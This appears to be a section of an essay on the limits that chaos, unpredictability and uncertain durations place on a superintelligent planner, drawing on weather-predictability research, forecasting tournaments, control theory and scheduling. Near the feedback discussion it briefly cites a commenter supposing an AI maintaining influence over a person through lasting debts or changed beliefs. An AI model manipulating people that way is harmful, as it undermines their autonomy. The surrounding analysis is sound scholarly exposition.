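A simplified pinball table shows how quickly small errors grow. Three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. If two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit its curved surface at points that face in slightly different directions. These directions differ by at least d/2 radians, with d in centimetres. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave on paths that differ by at least d radians. By the time they have travelled the 5 cm to the next disc, they are at least 5d apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies a small error in the ball's position by at least five.

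An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, over 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball forecast to hit the middle of a disc may miss it entirely. The formula gives the same answer. Here λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce, and the error takes 11.9 bounces to reach 2 cm.

Someone who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. An agent with a million times that precision could predict fewer than nine more. Even finer measurements would not add many bounces, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position is measured more precisely. These figures apply only if nobody touches the ball.

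### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

If measurements can keep improving, the formula sets no final limit on how far ahead a system can be predicted. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a chaotic system of this kind in 1963, using only three equations. In 1969 he proposed that the atmosphere does have a limit, beyond which no improvement in measurement would help.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains how small errors spread through a weather forecast. Errors in forecasting a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in forecasting the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in forecasting the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Each scale disturbs the next, so an error about an eddy soon becomes an error about a cloud, and later about the storm.

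Suppose a model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the errors at the old smallest scale, but errors at the new smallest scale grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. However often the forecaster repeats this, the total never exceeds

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

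*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* gives the idea a more general form. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) replaces the constant λ with a growth rate that rises as the error shrinks. If the rate is a × error^(−β), where a and β are positive constants, the time available is

T = (tolerated error^β − initial error^β) / (aβ)

As the initial error approaches zero, T approaches a finite limit instead of growing indefinitely. In Lorenz's calculations, this limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest movements of the atmosphere.

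Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have this property. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, critics of Lorenz's model mainly object that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an assumption about the energy of small eddies that belongs to a different kind of turbulence. The assumption matters because the argument works only if small eddies carry enough energy. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues add that known mathematical results about two-dimensional flow are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

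Experiments give the idea some support. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) compares pairs of moments when a turbulent flow in a laboratory was in almost the same state, and tracks how the later states diverged. The differences grew exponentially at first and then more slowly, as Lorenz's work had suggested.

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting began as a rough extrapolation. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Researchers used that doubling time to estimate a limit of about two weeks.

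Zhang and colleagues tested the limit by running sets of forecasts in a modern model, with starting states that differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty. After 15 days, the forecasts showed completely different weather. One had extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or slightly warm. The team concluded that a tenfold improvement in the starting data would add at most five days to useful forecasts. The same improvement would add ten days if errors always doubled every three days, so the result fits Lorenz's claim that small errors grow faster than large ones. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh disputed the method, and the team defended it in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

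### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned to forecast from decades of past weather rather than physical equations. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used it to test whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast more than two weeks ahead.

Researchers ran the weather model GraphCast from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, using the standard reconstruction of the weather at each time. They compared each forecast with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting data would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again, repeating the process many times. Ten days ahead, the corrected forecasts had 86% less error on average, and even the least improved had 77% less. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, the starting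 data was adjusted to reduce error over 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days; by the same standard, ordinary forecasts stay useful for about ten.

The corrections to the atmospheric states were about as large as the usual measurement errors, so the corrected states were plausible. Vonich and Hakim argued that large-scale weather must be predictable for at least 30 days, and that errors in small eddies may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

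Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the corrections depended on the weather of the following weeks. The corrections may also have compensated for errors in GraphCast. Similarly, if a dispatcher's model makes every van too slow, and he already knows when the parcels arrived, he can make the model's predictions match by recording each van as leaving earlier than it did. These false departure times would not help anyone with a better model.

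Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving the corrected data to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. The error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the corrected data, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), weakened their case further. They left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted the starting data. Changing 1,536 numbers in the model, about 0.004% of the total, removed 71% of the error at day ten. They could not separate real correction from overfitting, in which adjustments fit one stretch of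 weather without capturing anything general. They now say this casts doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence of a longer natural limit.

GraphCast is also an odd model for testing Lorenz's argument, because tiny errors do not grow rapidly in it as they do in detailed physical models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same problem in four more recent AI models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute it to training data that leave out small and fast movements. They ran four official versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. Forecasts were accurate for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only two days with one-hour steps, where tiny errors grew much faster.

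Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first study that AI models may lack this growth because it matters little for large-scale weather. Palmer thinks the models are missing real physics. Issuing forecasts from corrected starting data before the weather happened would settle much of the dispute, but nobody yet knows how to find the corrections in time.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

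Society has no equivalent of the Navier–Stokes equations, so researchers have to test how predictable it is. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues organised one of the largest tests, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020).

They used a long-running study of American children, many of them born to unmarried parents. Each team received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. It had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

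- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family had trouble paying for basic needs
- whether it had been evicted
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken job training

The teams could see these outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had kept back.

160 teams submitted valid predictions. The score was R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for trouble with basic needs, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller. A simple model that an expert built from four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

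The challenge is good evidence that thousands of variables can add little to a few well-chosen ones, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, and six times as many variables. Such data could contain a complicated pattern that no method could distinguish from coincidence.

### Three reasons for a bad forecast

A forecast can fail because the forecaster used the data badly, because nobody collected the right data, or because no possible measurement could have shown what would happen. In meteorology, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish practical predictability, which better models and measurements can extend, from intrinsic predictability, the limit that remains however good the models and measurements are.

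Greater intelligence directly reduces only the prediction errors that come from using data badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams with very different methods made similar predictions and tended to be wrong about the same families, which suggests that better methods alone would not have helped much. A more capable agent might still have done better by deciding what else to measure, such as whether a child had a teacher who took an interest in her, but collecting that data would have required time and access to people.

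Irreducible uncertainty is harder to identify because it depends on when the forecaster has to answer and what instruments exist. Someone who bets before a coin is tossed can only guess, but someone who bets while it is in the air might predict the result well with a fast enough camera and computer. Physics sets a limit on predicting the pinball table that no instrument can beat, whereas the most accurate predictions of a child's grades so far show only the minimum that is predictable.

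Researchers can narrow down the sources of forecast error by changing one thing at a time. If forecasts improve when a model is trained on ten times as many families, some of the error came from having too few examples. If they improve when the model is also given new kinds of information, some of it came from missing data. If neither change improves forecasts any further, the remaining error may be irreducible, although an important variable that nobody has thought to measure would produce the same result.

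### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now predict world events about as well as the best human forecasters, though they were still behind in October 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the error score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. It also notes that the model was already better than the median member of the public.

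The gap then closed on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on the data-based questions in May. Later, a system from the company Cassi became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from markets and forecasting sites.

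Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran a tournament in early 2026 with 173 AI systems and 297 scored questions. Its professional forecasters still beat the AI systems, but only narrowly. Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Metaculus's own AI entry came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026, but 33rd out of 54 among those who answered most of the questions. An AI system has won one of these Cups for the first time. With so few questions and so many entrants, any winner needs some luck, so the win is less informative than the steady improvement across all these tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few top superforecasters no longer felt confident of beating the AI systems.

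Parity between the best AI systems and superforecasters is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that good human forecasters are already near the limit. But we would also see parity briefly if AI systems were in the process of overtaking people. The claim will look strong if the systems stay level with superforecasters for several years while improving at other work, and it would be refuted if the systems took a widening lead.

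The tests also cover only short periods. Every scored question in the Metaculus tournament was due to resolve between January and May 2026. A system that can forecast an election three months away hasn't shown that it can forecast the state of an industry in ten years.

### Why averages can be easier to predict than details

Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer there next July than next January. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz explained that both can be true because climate is the statistics of the weather over a long period, and predicting those does not require getting the days in the right order.

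*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) distinguishes two kinds of climate prediction. The first is predicting how weather statistics will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. This may be possible if something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, influences the weather. The second is predicting how the statistics would differ under another condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. A scientist can do this by running a model many times under each condition and comparing the averages, even though every individual day in those runs is wrong.

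If the moving object squares its position each second and subtracts 2 instead of 1.9, errors double every second on average, and an error of one angstrom ruins the forecast in a little over half a minute. Yet from almost any starting point between −2 and 2, the object spends exactly one third of its time beyond +1 in the long run, so a forecaster who cannot predict its position in an hour can still give the right odds that it will be beyond +1.

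Totals are also easier to predict when individual errors cancel. Suppose each of a million parcels has a 2% chance of arriving late, independently of the others. Nobody can say which parcels will be late, but the number of late parcels will be within 280 of 20,000 about 19 times in 20. If there is also a 10% chance of a storm that delays another 100,000 parcels, the average rises to 30,000, but the actual number will be close to either 20,000 or 120,000. Predicting the total closely then requires predicting the storm, however many parcels there are.

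For this reason, a dispatcher may get a better forecast by leaving variables out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a standard artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models that learned only from coarse records of the slow variables predicted them about seven times more accurately than models that learned from everything in full detail. The simpler models had learned the usual effect of the fast variables without the errors that come from tracking them. This is good evidence that planners do well to ignore most variables, although it comes from an artificial system. Leaving out detail also has a drawback, since AI weather models do poorly on extreme events unlike any in their training data.

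Averages, too, can be predicted only so far ahead. Lorenz suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages 20 years ahead but not 100. He also pointed out that some systems have more than one possible climate, and that chance may decide which one they settle into. AI Impacts adds that in some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably. Economies may well be like this. In 1990, a parcel company could have used past averages to forecast the next year's volume, but not the later effect of online shopping.

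### Whether an agent can know its own horizon

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, December 2025) argues that no agent can always know in advance when its forecasts will stop working. More precisely, it claims that a consistent reasoning program cannot compute how far ahead it can forecast accurately in arbitrary chaotic environments. The argument combines the horizon formula with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of rules capable of arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

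The paper only sketches a proof, and the sketch has a serious gap. Ganguly links the task to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve that problem in every case. But he doesn't show that a program able to compute its own horizon could also solve the halting problem, which he would need to do to prove the claim.

One of his assumptions even suggests the opposite. He assumes that the agent's error grows at least exponentially, so it must exceed any tolerance within a finite time. An agent that knows the system's rules could run its usual simulation alongside a far more precise one, from the same starting point, until the two differ by more than the tolerance, which is certain to happen for that starting point.

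The claim might still be true of some broader class of environments, but it would apply only to an agent that needed an exact answer in every possible case, and planners rarely need one. Weather services, for example, typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. When the forecasts stay close together, the atmosphere is predictable, and when they spread apart quickly, forecasters know not to rely on any one of them for long.

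## Whether feedback can replace prediction

An agent that keeps checking the world and correcting its course may not need long forecasts. Suppose a boat's distance from its course doubles every hour. If it starts one metre off and nobody steers it, it will be about four kilometres off after twelve hours. If a pilot steers it back to within a metre of the course every hour, it will never be more than two metres off. The pilot only needs to know where the boat is now and roughly what it will do in the next hour.

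The main reply to the argument that chaos limits planning is that feedback can replace prediction. People who make this reply accept that nobody can forecast a chaotic system far ahead, but they deny that an agent needs to.

### Planning again after every step

Engineers run oil refineries and many other plants by receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. A dispatcher could use it like this:

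1. At 8 a.m., plan deliveries for the next four hours.
2. Send out the vans for the first hour only.
3. At 9 a.m., check which parcels have arrived and what new orders have come in.
4. Discard the rest of the old plan, make a new one that runs until 1 p.m., and repeat.

The later hours of each plan rarely happen as written. The dispatcher includes them to avoid choices at 8 a.m. that would cause trouble at 11, such as sending every van to the far side of the city.

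The can-collecting robot from the earlier example shows how far ahead such a planner needs to look. On a low battery, a robot that plans two steps ahead values waiting at 1.9 and recharging at 1.8, so it waits, and it makes the same choice at every later step. A robot that plans three steps ahead values recharging at 3.02 and waiting at 2.71, so it recharges. If it makes a new three-step plan after every action, it follows the best possible policy.

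Other problems require planning further ahead. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a problem's rewards and transitions that limit how much a planner with an accurate model can lose by planning only a short way ahead.

When the model is inaccurate, looking further ahead can make decisions worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, or a horizon of about 100 steps. A planner estimated each MDP using 5 to 50 short runs of random actions, then planned with various discount factors. The discount factor that produced the best policy for the true problem averaged less than 0.65, or a horizon of about three steps, and it rose as the planner got more data.

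The explanation is overfitting. With a discount factor of 0, the planner simply takes the largest immediate reward, so mistakes about what happens next can't mislead it. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on what the planner believes about those later effects. With ten states and two actions, there are eventually at least 256 of them. The planner is then more likely to choose a policy that looks good only because of a coincidence in the data. Jiang and colleagues prove that, when the planner knows the rewards, its loss is very likely to be at most

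R (γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n]

where γ₀ is the true discount factor and γ is the one the planner uses. R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be best at γ, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and n is the number of times the planner has seen each action in each state. Raising γ towards γ₀ shrinks the first term, which is the cost of being short-sighted, but increases the second, which is the cost of trusting a bad model. Four times as much data halves the second term.

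They found a similar pattern with an accurate model but too little computation. In a task where a robot looks for valuable rocks, their planner simulated possible futures from its current state before each action. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, it earned the most reward by looking an intermediate distance ahead, and that distance grew with the number of simulations.

Short horizons work well in random MDPs because the effects of any one choice fade within a few steps. If a problem gave no reward until step fifty, a three-step planner would have no reason to start working towards it. So the experiments support matching the horizon to the quality of the model, and a more capable agent with a better model could benefit from planning further ahead. It could also find the right horizon by planning from part of its data and testing the plans on the rest. In the experiments, this method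 did almost as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Feedback can also hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. A chaotic system typically comes close to infinitely many patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These patterns are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system soon moves away. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) proposed choosing one of these patterns, waiting until the system wanders near it, and then making a small adjustment that moves the system towards it.

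The object that squares its position each second and subtracts 2 is a simple case. At −1 metres it stays put, because (−1)² − 2 = −1, but any small error doubles every second. Suppose an agent can change the 2 by up to 0.01. If the object reaches −1.004, it would move to about −0.992 without a correction. The agent can subtract 2.008 instead, which puts the object almost exactly on −1.

The agent has to wait until the object comes within about half a centimetre of −1, which takes 18 minutes on average. If its largest nudge were a tenth the size, it would wait about three hours. Once the object is that close, the agent can hold it there for as long as it likes by making a correction every second. Ott and Spano (1995) point out in a later article, also called *Controlling Chaos*, that chaos prevents long-range prediction but lets an agent control a system with tiny changes.

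Ott and colleagues found the same trade-off between the size of the nudges and the wait. The agent can learn what their method needs from measurements, without knowing the system's equations. But a large enough random disturbance can knock the system out of the pattern, and the agent then has to wait for it to return. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between two patterns at will.

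The method has two drawbacks for a more ambitious agent. It works only for patterns that the system already has, which may not include the one the agent wants. The wait can also grow very quickly with the number of variables. To catch two of these objects near −1 at the same moment, the agent would wait about four and a half days on average, and to catch three, nearly six years. It could avoid this by catching them one at a time only if it had a separate control for each.

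### Whether control requires prediction

Commenters on the AI Impacts essay about chaos and superintelligence disagreed about whether control requires prediction. One wrote that intelligence is about acting to "funnel the probability mass of the universe in intended directions", and that people deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. Another called chaotic systems "steerable", arguing that an agent with even a tiny influence over one could largely control it as far into the future as it liked, given precise enough measurements and a good enough model. A third replied that no agent can control more than it can predict.

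These claims are compatible if they refer to different lengths of time. To choose a nudge, an agent has to predict what the nudge will do before its next chance to correct the system. It doesn't have to predict the system's detailed state a year later if it can keep making corrections until then. Another commenter accepted the claim about steering, but "only with ongoing intervention".

With feedback, an agent may therefore be able to control something for ten years even if nobody can forecast it that far ahead. Feedback gives less reason to think that a superintelligence would do this much better than people. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, and where corrections are quick and easy, a simple controller may do almost as well as a much more intelligent one.

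### How much information control needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described control as a game. The world chooses a disturbance, the agent sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby assumed that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. If there are nine disturbances and three responses, each outcome can then occur for at most three of the disturbances, so even the best strategy leaves at least three different outcomes. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the rule is

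V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, an agent that wants the same outcome every time needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. It needs fewer if one response works for many disturbances. For example, a good roof keeps parcels dry in every kind of rain. *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes this as buffering, which reduces the need for active control.

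The agent also has to find out which disturbance has occurred. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and it takes a million bits a day to describe the movements of each. His signallers can send him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the total. However clever he is, he can't respond to movements that nobody reports. He can let officers on the spot deal with most of the movements, and an AI could station copies of itself wherever it needed to respond.

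Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit. They measure uncertainty about a system's state in bits, so a switch that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit. Their theorem is

reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered

Suppose an agent can either flip the switch or leave it alone. Without looking, it can't make either position more likely. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off. But if it has a button that turns the switch off from either position, it doesn't need to look. Open-loop control works well when an action leads to the same result from many starting points.

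Greater intelligence can't remove such limits. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes related limits on any controller, including one that learns, that keeps a system stable using only past and present information. However, Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers only a single round of observation and action. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves systems with many interacting parts and controllers with memory to future work.

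### A million drifting boats

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which information must flow to keep an unstable system under control. Suppose the pilot of the drifting boat works from the shore and knows its position to within a one-metre band. Each hour the band doubles in width and fresh wind adds another metre, so one metre becomes three. If the boat can then signal whether it is in the left, middle or right third of the band, the pilot is back to one metre. If it can signal only left or right, the band is 1.5 metres wide after the first signal and two metres after the next, and it keeps growing by half a metre every hour.

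An hourly report of "left" or "right" carries one bit, which is just enough to offset the doubling of the error but leaves no capacity to correct for the wind. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if errors multiply by a factor of *a* at each step, the controller needs ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 possible messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. Exact doubling therefore requires three possible messages, and any slower growth requires two. If message length can vary, an average of just over log₂ *a* bits per step is enough, which is just over one bit an hour for the boat.

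Their controller also handles occasional violent gusts, using only simple arithmetic. Most of its messages give the boat's position within the expected band, but at regular intervals a message shows whether the boat is still inside that band. If it isn't, the controller searches wider and wider bands until it finds the boat.

For a system with many variables, the minimum data rate is the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors greater than 1, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). Variables whose errors shrink on their own add nothing to the sum. A million independent boats whose errors each double every hour together need just over a million bits an hour, or about 280 bits a second. A home internet connection of 100 million bits a second could carry 360,000 times as much.

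Real systems would need more than the minimum bit rate. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that unknown disturbances and slow communication can only raise that minimum, and *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that on a noisy channel, each source of instability needs its own reliable stream of messages. But even a requirement a thousand times higher would use less than 1% of the home connection.

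Equipment is harder to supply. Each of the million boats needs an instrument to measure its position and something to push it back. If the boats have no motors and one tug can correct twelve of them an hour, the agent needs more than 83,000 tugs. It can't replace them with one very powerful tug that pushes every boat the same way, since some boats have drifted left and others right.

Delay is also a problem. If it takes ten hours to measure a boat's position and get a tug to it, a one-metre error grows to about a kilometre, so the agent has to predict where the boat will be when the tug arrives. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method for controlling chaos to systems that change too fast for it. The controller works out each nudge one or more cycles in advance, so it has to predict further ahead.

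Sensors, actuators (the devices that make the corrections) and quick responses are therefore scarcer than bandwidth. A superintelligence might need fewer of them if it tied the boats together or built a harbour, though it would still have to get the harbour built. Either change would leave far fewer drifting variables to correct.

### Where feedback fails

Feedback helps most when an agent can notice a failure in time and try again. In the earlier example of a twenty-step plan, each step had a 92% chance of success even with flawless planning, and the whole plan worked about 19% of the time. If the agent can retry any failed step once, with the same chance of success, the plan works about 88% of the time. If three of the steps allow no second attempt, as with launching a rocket or starting a war, the plan works about 70% of the time.

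Long delays leave few opportunities for correction. An agent that learns the result of each decision after an hour can make thousands of corrections a year, while one that waits ten years can make three in thirty years. Feedback therefore helps little with the long-term goals Barak and Edelman discuss, unless the agent can find early signs of success.

An agent can also lose contact with what it controls. Suppose it is holding the chaotic object within a tenth of a millimetre of −1 when its sensor fails. The error doubles every second, so after 13 seconds it is about 80 centimetres. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay suggested that if an AI had to keep correcting its influence over a person, a retreat in the countryside might clear the person's mind. But the commenter called that condition "a big if", and some influences, such as a debt or a sincere change of belief, would last without correction.

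An agent can reduce these problems by trying a risky step on a small scale first, or by putting off irreversible steps until it knows more. A parcel company can test a new sorting system in one depot before installing it everywhere. The test might take six months, though, and by then a competitor may have taken the contract.

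## Planning when durations and deadlines are unknown

Running a small trial first makes sense only if there is time for it. A dispatcher testing a sorting system in one depot may not know whether the test will take three months or nine, or how long the contract will stay open. Unknown durations mostly affect how an agent should arrange its steps, while unknown deadlines affect which steps are worth starting.

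### Why projects finish late

Suppose two crews each fit out half of a depot, which can open only when both have finished. Each job takes either one week or three, with equal probability, so each takes two weeks on average. But the depot opens after one week only if both crews are quick, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it opens after three weeks, so the average wait is 2.5 weeks. With ten such jobs, the average wait is 2.998 weeks, and the chance of finishing within two weeks is 1 in 1,024.

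Möhring (2001), in *Scheduling under Uncertainty*, proves that a schedule using the average duration of every task underestimates the average length of the project, unless one chain of tasks is certain to be the longest. The error can grow without limit as the number of tasks increases or their durations become more variable.

These calculations assume that the durations vary independently. If the only possible delay were a strike that slowed all ten jobs, the project would take one week or three with equal probability, for an average of two. A planner therefore needs to know which delays have a common cause, as well as how long each task usually takes.

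Rare delays matter in very large plans. If each of a million independent tasks has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking a year, about ten will. The chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000, so a plan that needs every task to finish will almost certainly take a year, no matter who made it. A plan that can go ahead with a few tasks unfinished may take much less time.

### The chance of finishing on time

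Since the 1950s, project managers have used PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which treats each task's duration as random. The traditional version uses only the chain of tasks with the longest average duration, so it leaves out delays on other chains.

Hagstrom (1988), in *Computational complexity of PERT problems*, proved that computing the exact probability that a project finishes by a given date is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, and #P-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Computing the project's exact average length is at least as hard as computing this probability.

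Her proof, which Möhring explains, starts from a network of roads, each of which may be closed. Computing the chance that some route from start to finish is open was already known to be #P-complete. She replaces each road with a task that takes no time if the road is closed and a fixed time if it is open, with the times chosen so that every complete route adds up to the same total. The project then takes that full total if and only if some route is open, so computing the chance of finishing early would also solve the road problem.

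Ando (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Path Length Distributions with Edges i.i.d. Random*, proves that the problem stays #P-hard even if every duration follows the same simple distribution, such as the uniform or the normal. Chip designers face the same problem when they estimate how long signals will take to cross a circuit. Ando also gives an exact method that takes polynomial time when the network is close enough to a tree, but even at treewidth 2, only slightly more tangled than a tree, the upper bound on the number of steps is about n^14 for a network of n points. For 100 points, that is 10^28 steps if the hidden constant is 1.

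A single chain of tasks is much easier in practice. *Estimating the Probability of Meeting a Deadline in Hierarchical Plans* (2015) points out that the average length of a chain is the sum of the tasks' average durations, but the chance of meeting a deadline is still NP-hard to compute. It is hard only when the durations can add up to a huge number of different totals. If a chain has 1,000 tasks and each takes a whole number of days from 1 to 30, a computer can calculate the exact distribution one task at a time with fewer than half a billion multiplications. Rounding durations to whole days doesn't make general networks easy in the same way. Hagstrom proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve them in time that grows only polynomially with the number of possible project lengths.

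Planners can avoid these difficulties by sampling. A computer draws a random duration for each task, calculates when the project would finish, and repeats. After 10,000 independent runs, the share that finished on time will be within one percentage point of the true probability about 19 times in 20, however many tasks there are. The time each run takes grows only in proportion to the number of tasks and links between them. Sampling gives poor estimates of the probability of rare disasters, because a 1 in 10,000 event will occur only about once in 10,000 runs.

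Möhring reports that even cruder methods do well. He and two colleagues tested several on projects with up to 1,200 tasks, comparing their results with over 1.5 million simulated runs of each project. One method needs only the average and variance of each task's duration. It treats the length of each long chain of tasks as normally distributed and combines the chains as if they were independent. The methods' average errors were mostly below 1% on one set of projects and between 1.6% and 3.7% on another.

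So the #P results are a poor reason to think that unknown durations would stop a superintelligence. People can already estimate a project's finishing time well if they know how its task durations vary. But the methods Möhring tested assume that the durations are independent and that the planner knows their distributions, or at least their averages and variances. For a task that nobody has done before, the planner has to guess the average and variance, and even a million simulations won't correct a wrong guess.

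### Strategies that work for any duration

When a planner needs a guarantee instead of a probability, it can use a simple temporal network with uncertainty, which is a list of events with limits on the time between them. The planner chooses when some of the events happen. The other events mark the ends of processes whose durations it can't choose, although it knows the shortest and longest time each can take. Researchers say that "nature" picks these durations.

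*Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* sets out three standards for such a network. The network is strongly controllable if one fixed timetable satisfies every limit, whatever the durations turn out to be. It is dynamically controllable if some strategy always satisfies the limits using only the durations observed so far. It is weakly controllable if every set of durations has a timetable that works, though the planner might have to know the durations in advance to choose it.

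In a simple example with three events, a refrigerated van carrying vaccine leaves a depot, the van arrives at a hospital, and a crew starts work there. The journey takes between two and five hours. The dispatcher has to start the crew no more than an hour before or after the van arrives, because an earlier start would waste money on waiting staff and a later one would let the vaccine spoil.

No fixed start time for the crew works, because the crew can't start before hour four if the journey takes five hours but must start by hour three if it takes two. The dispatcher can instead start the crew when the van arrives or at hour four, whichever comes sooner. If the van arrives after two and a half hours, the crew starts at once. If it arrives after four hours and forty minutes, the crew has been waiting for forty minutes. The network is therefore dynamically controllable but not strongly controllable.

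Now suppose the crew must already be at work when the van arrives, but still isn't allowed to start more than an hour early. Every journey time has a suitable start time, but the dispatcher can't tell at hour two whether the van is about to arrive or is three hours away. The network is now only weakly controllable, so even a superintelligent dispatcher has no strategy that always works. A message from the driver an hour before arrival would solve the problem.

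Nilsson, Doherty and Kvarnström give a domestic example in *Incremental Dynamic Controllability in Cubic Worst-Case Time*. A man wants dinner to be ready within five minutes of his wife's return. Her shopping takes 30 to 60 minutes, her drive home 35 to 40, and his cooking 25 to 30. He can't fix a start time in advance, but he can start cooking ten minutes after she calls to say she is leaving the shop. Dinner will then be ready 35 to 40 minutes after the call, and she will arrive in the same window, so the two will be at most five minutes apart however long the shopping takes.

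A computer can test for dynamic controllability in polynomial time. It checks events three at a time and works out new limits, such as that the crew can't start until the van arrives or four hours have passed. It repeats this until it finds a contradiction or no new limits follow. Nilsson and colleagues' method updates the test whenever a planner adds an action, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of events.

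For 10,000 events, the cube of the number of events is a trillion steps, which take about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. For a million events, it is 10^18 steps, which take about 32 years. A machine ten million times faster would finish the larger case in under two minutes, so greater speed would help a great deal here.

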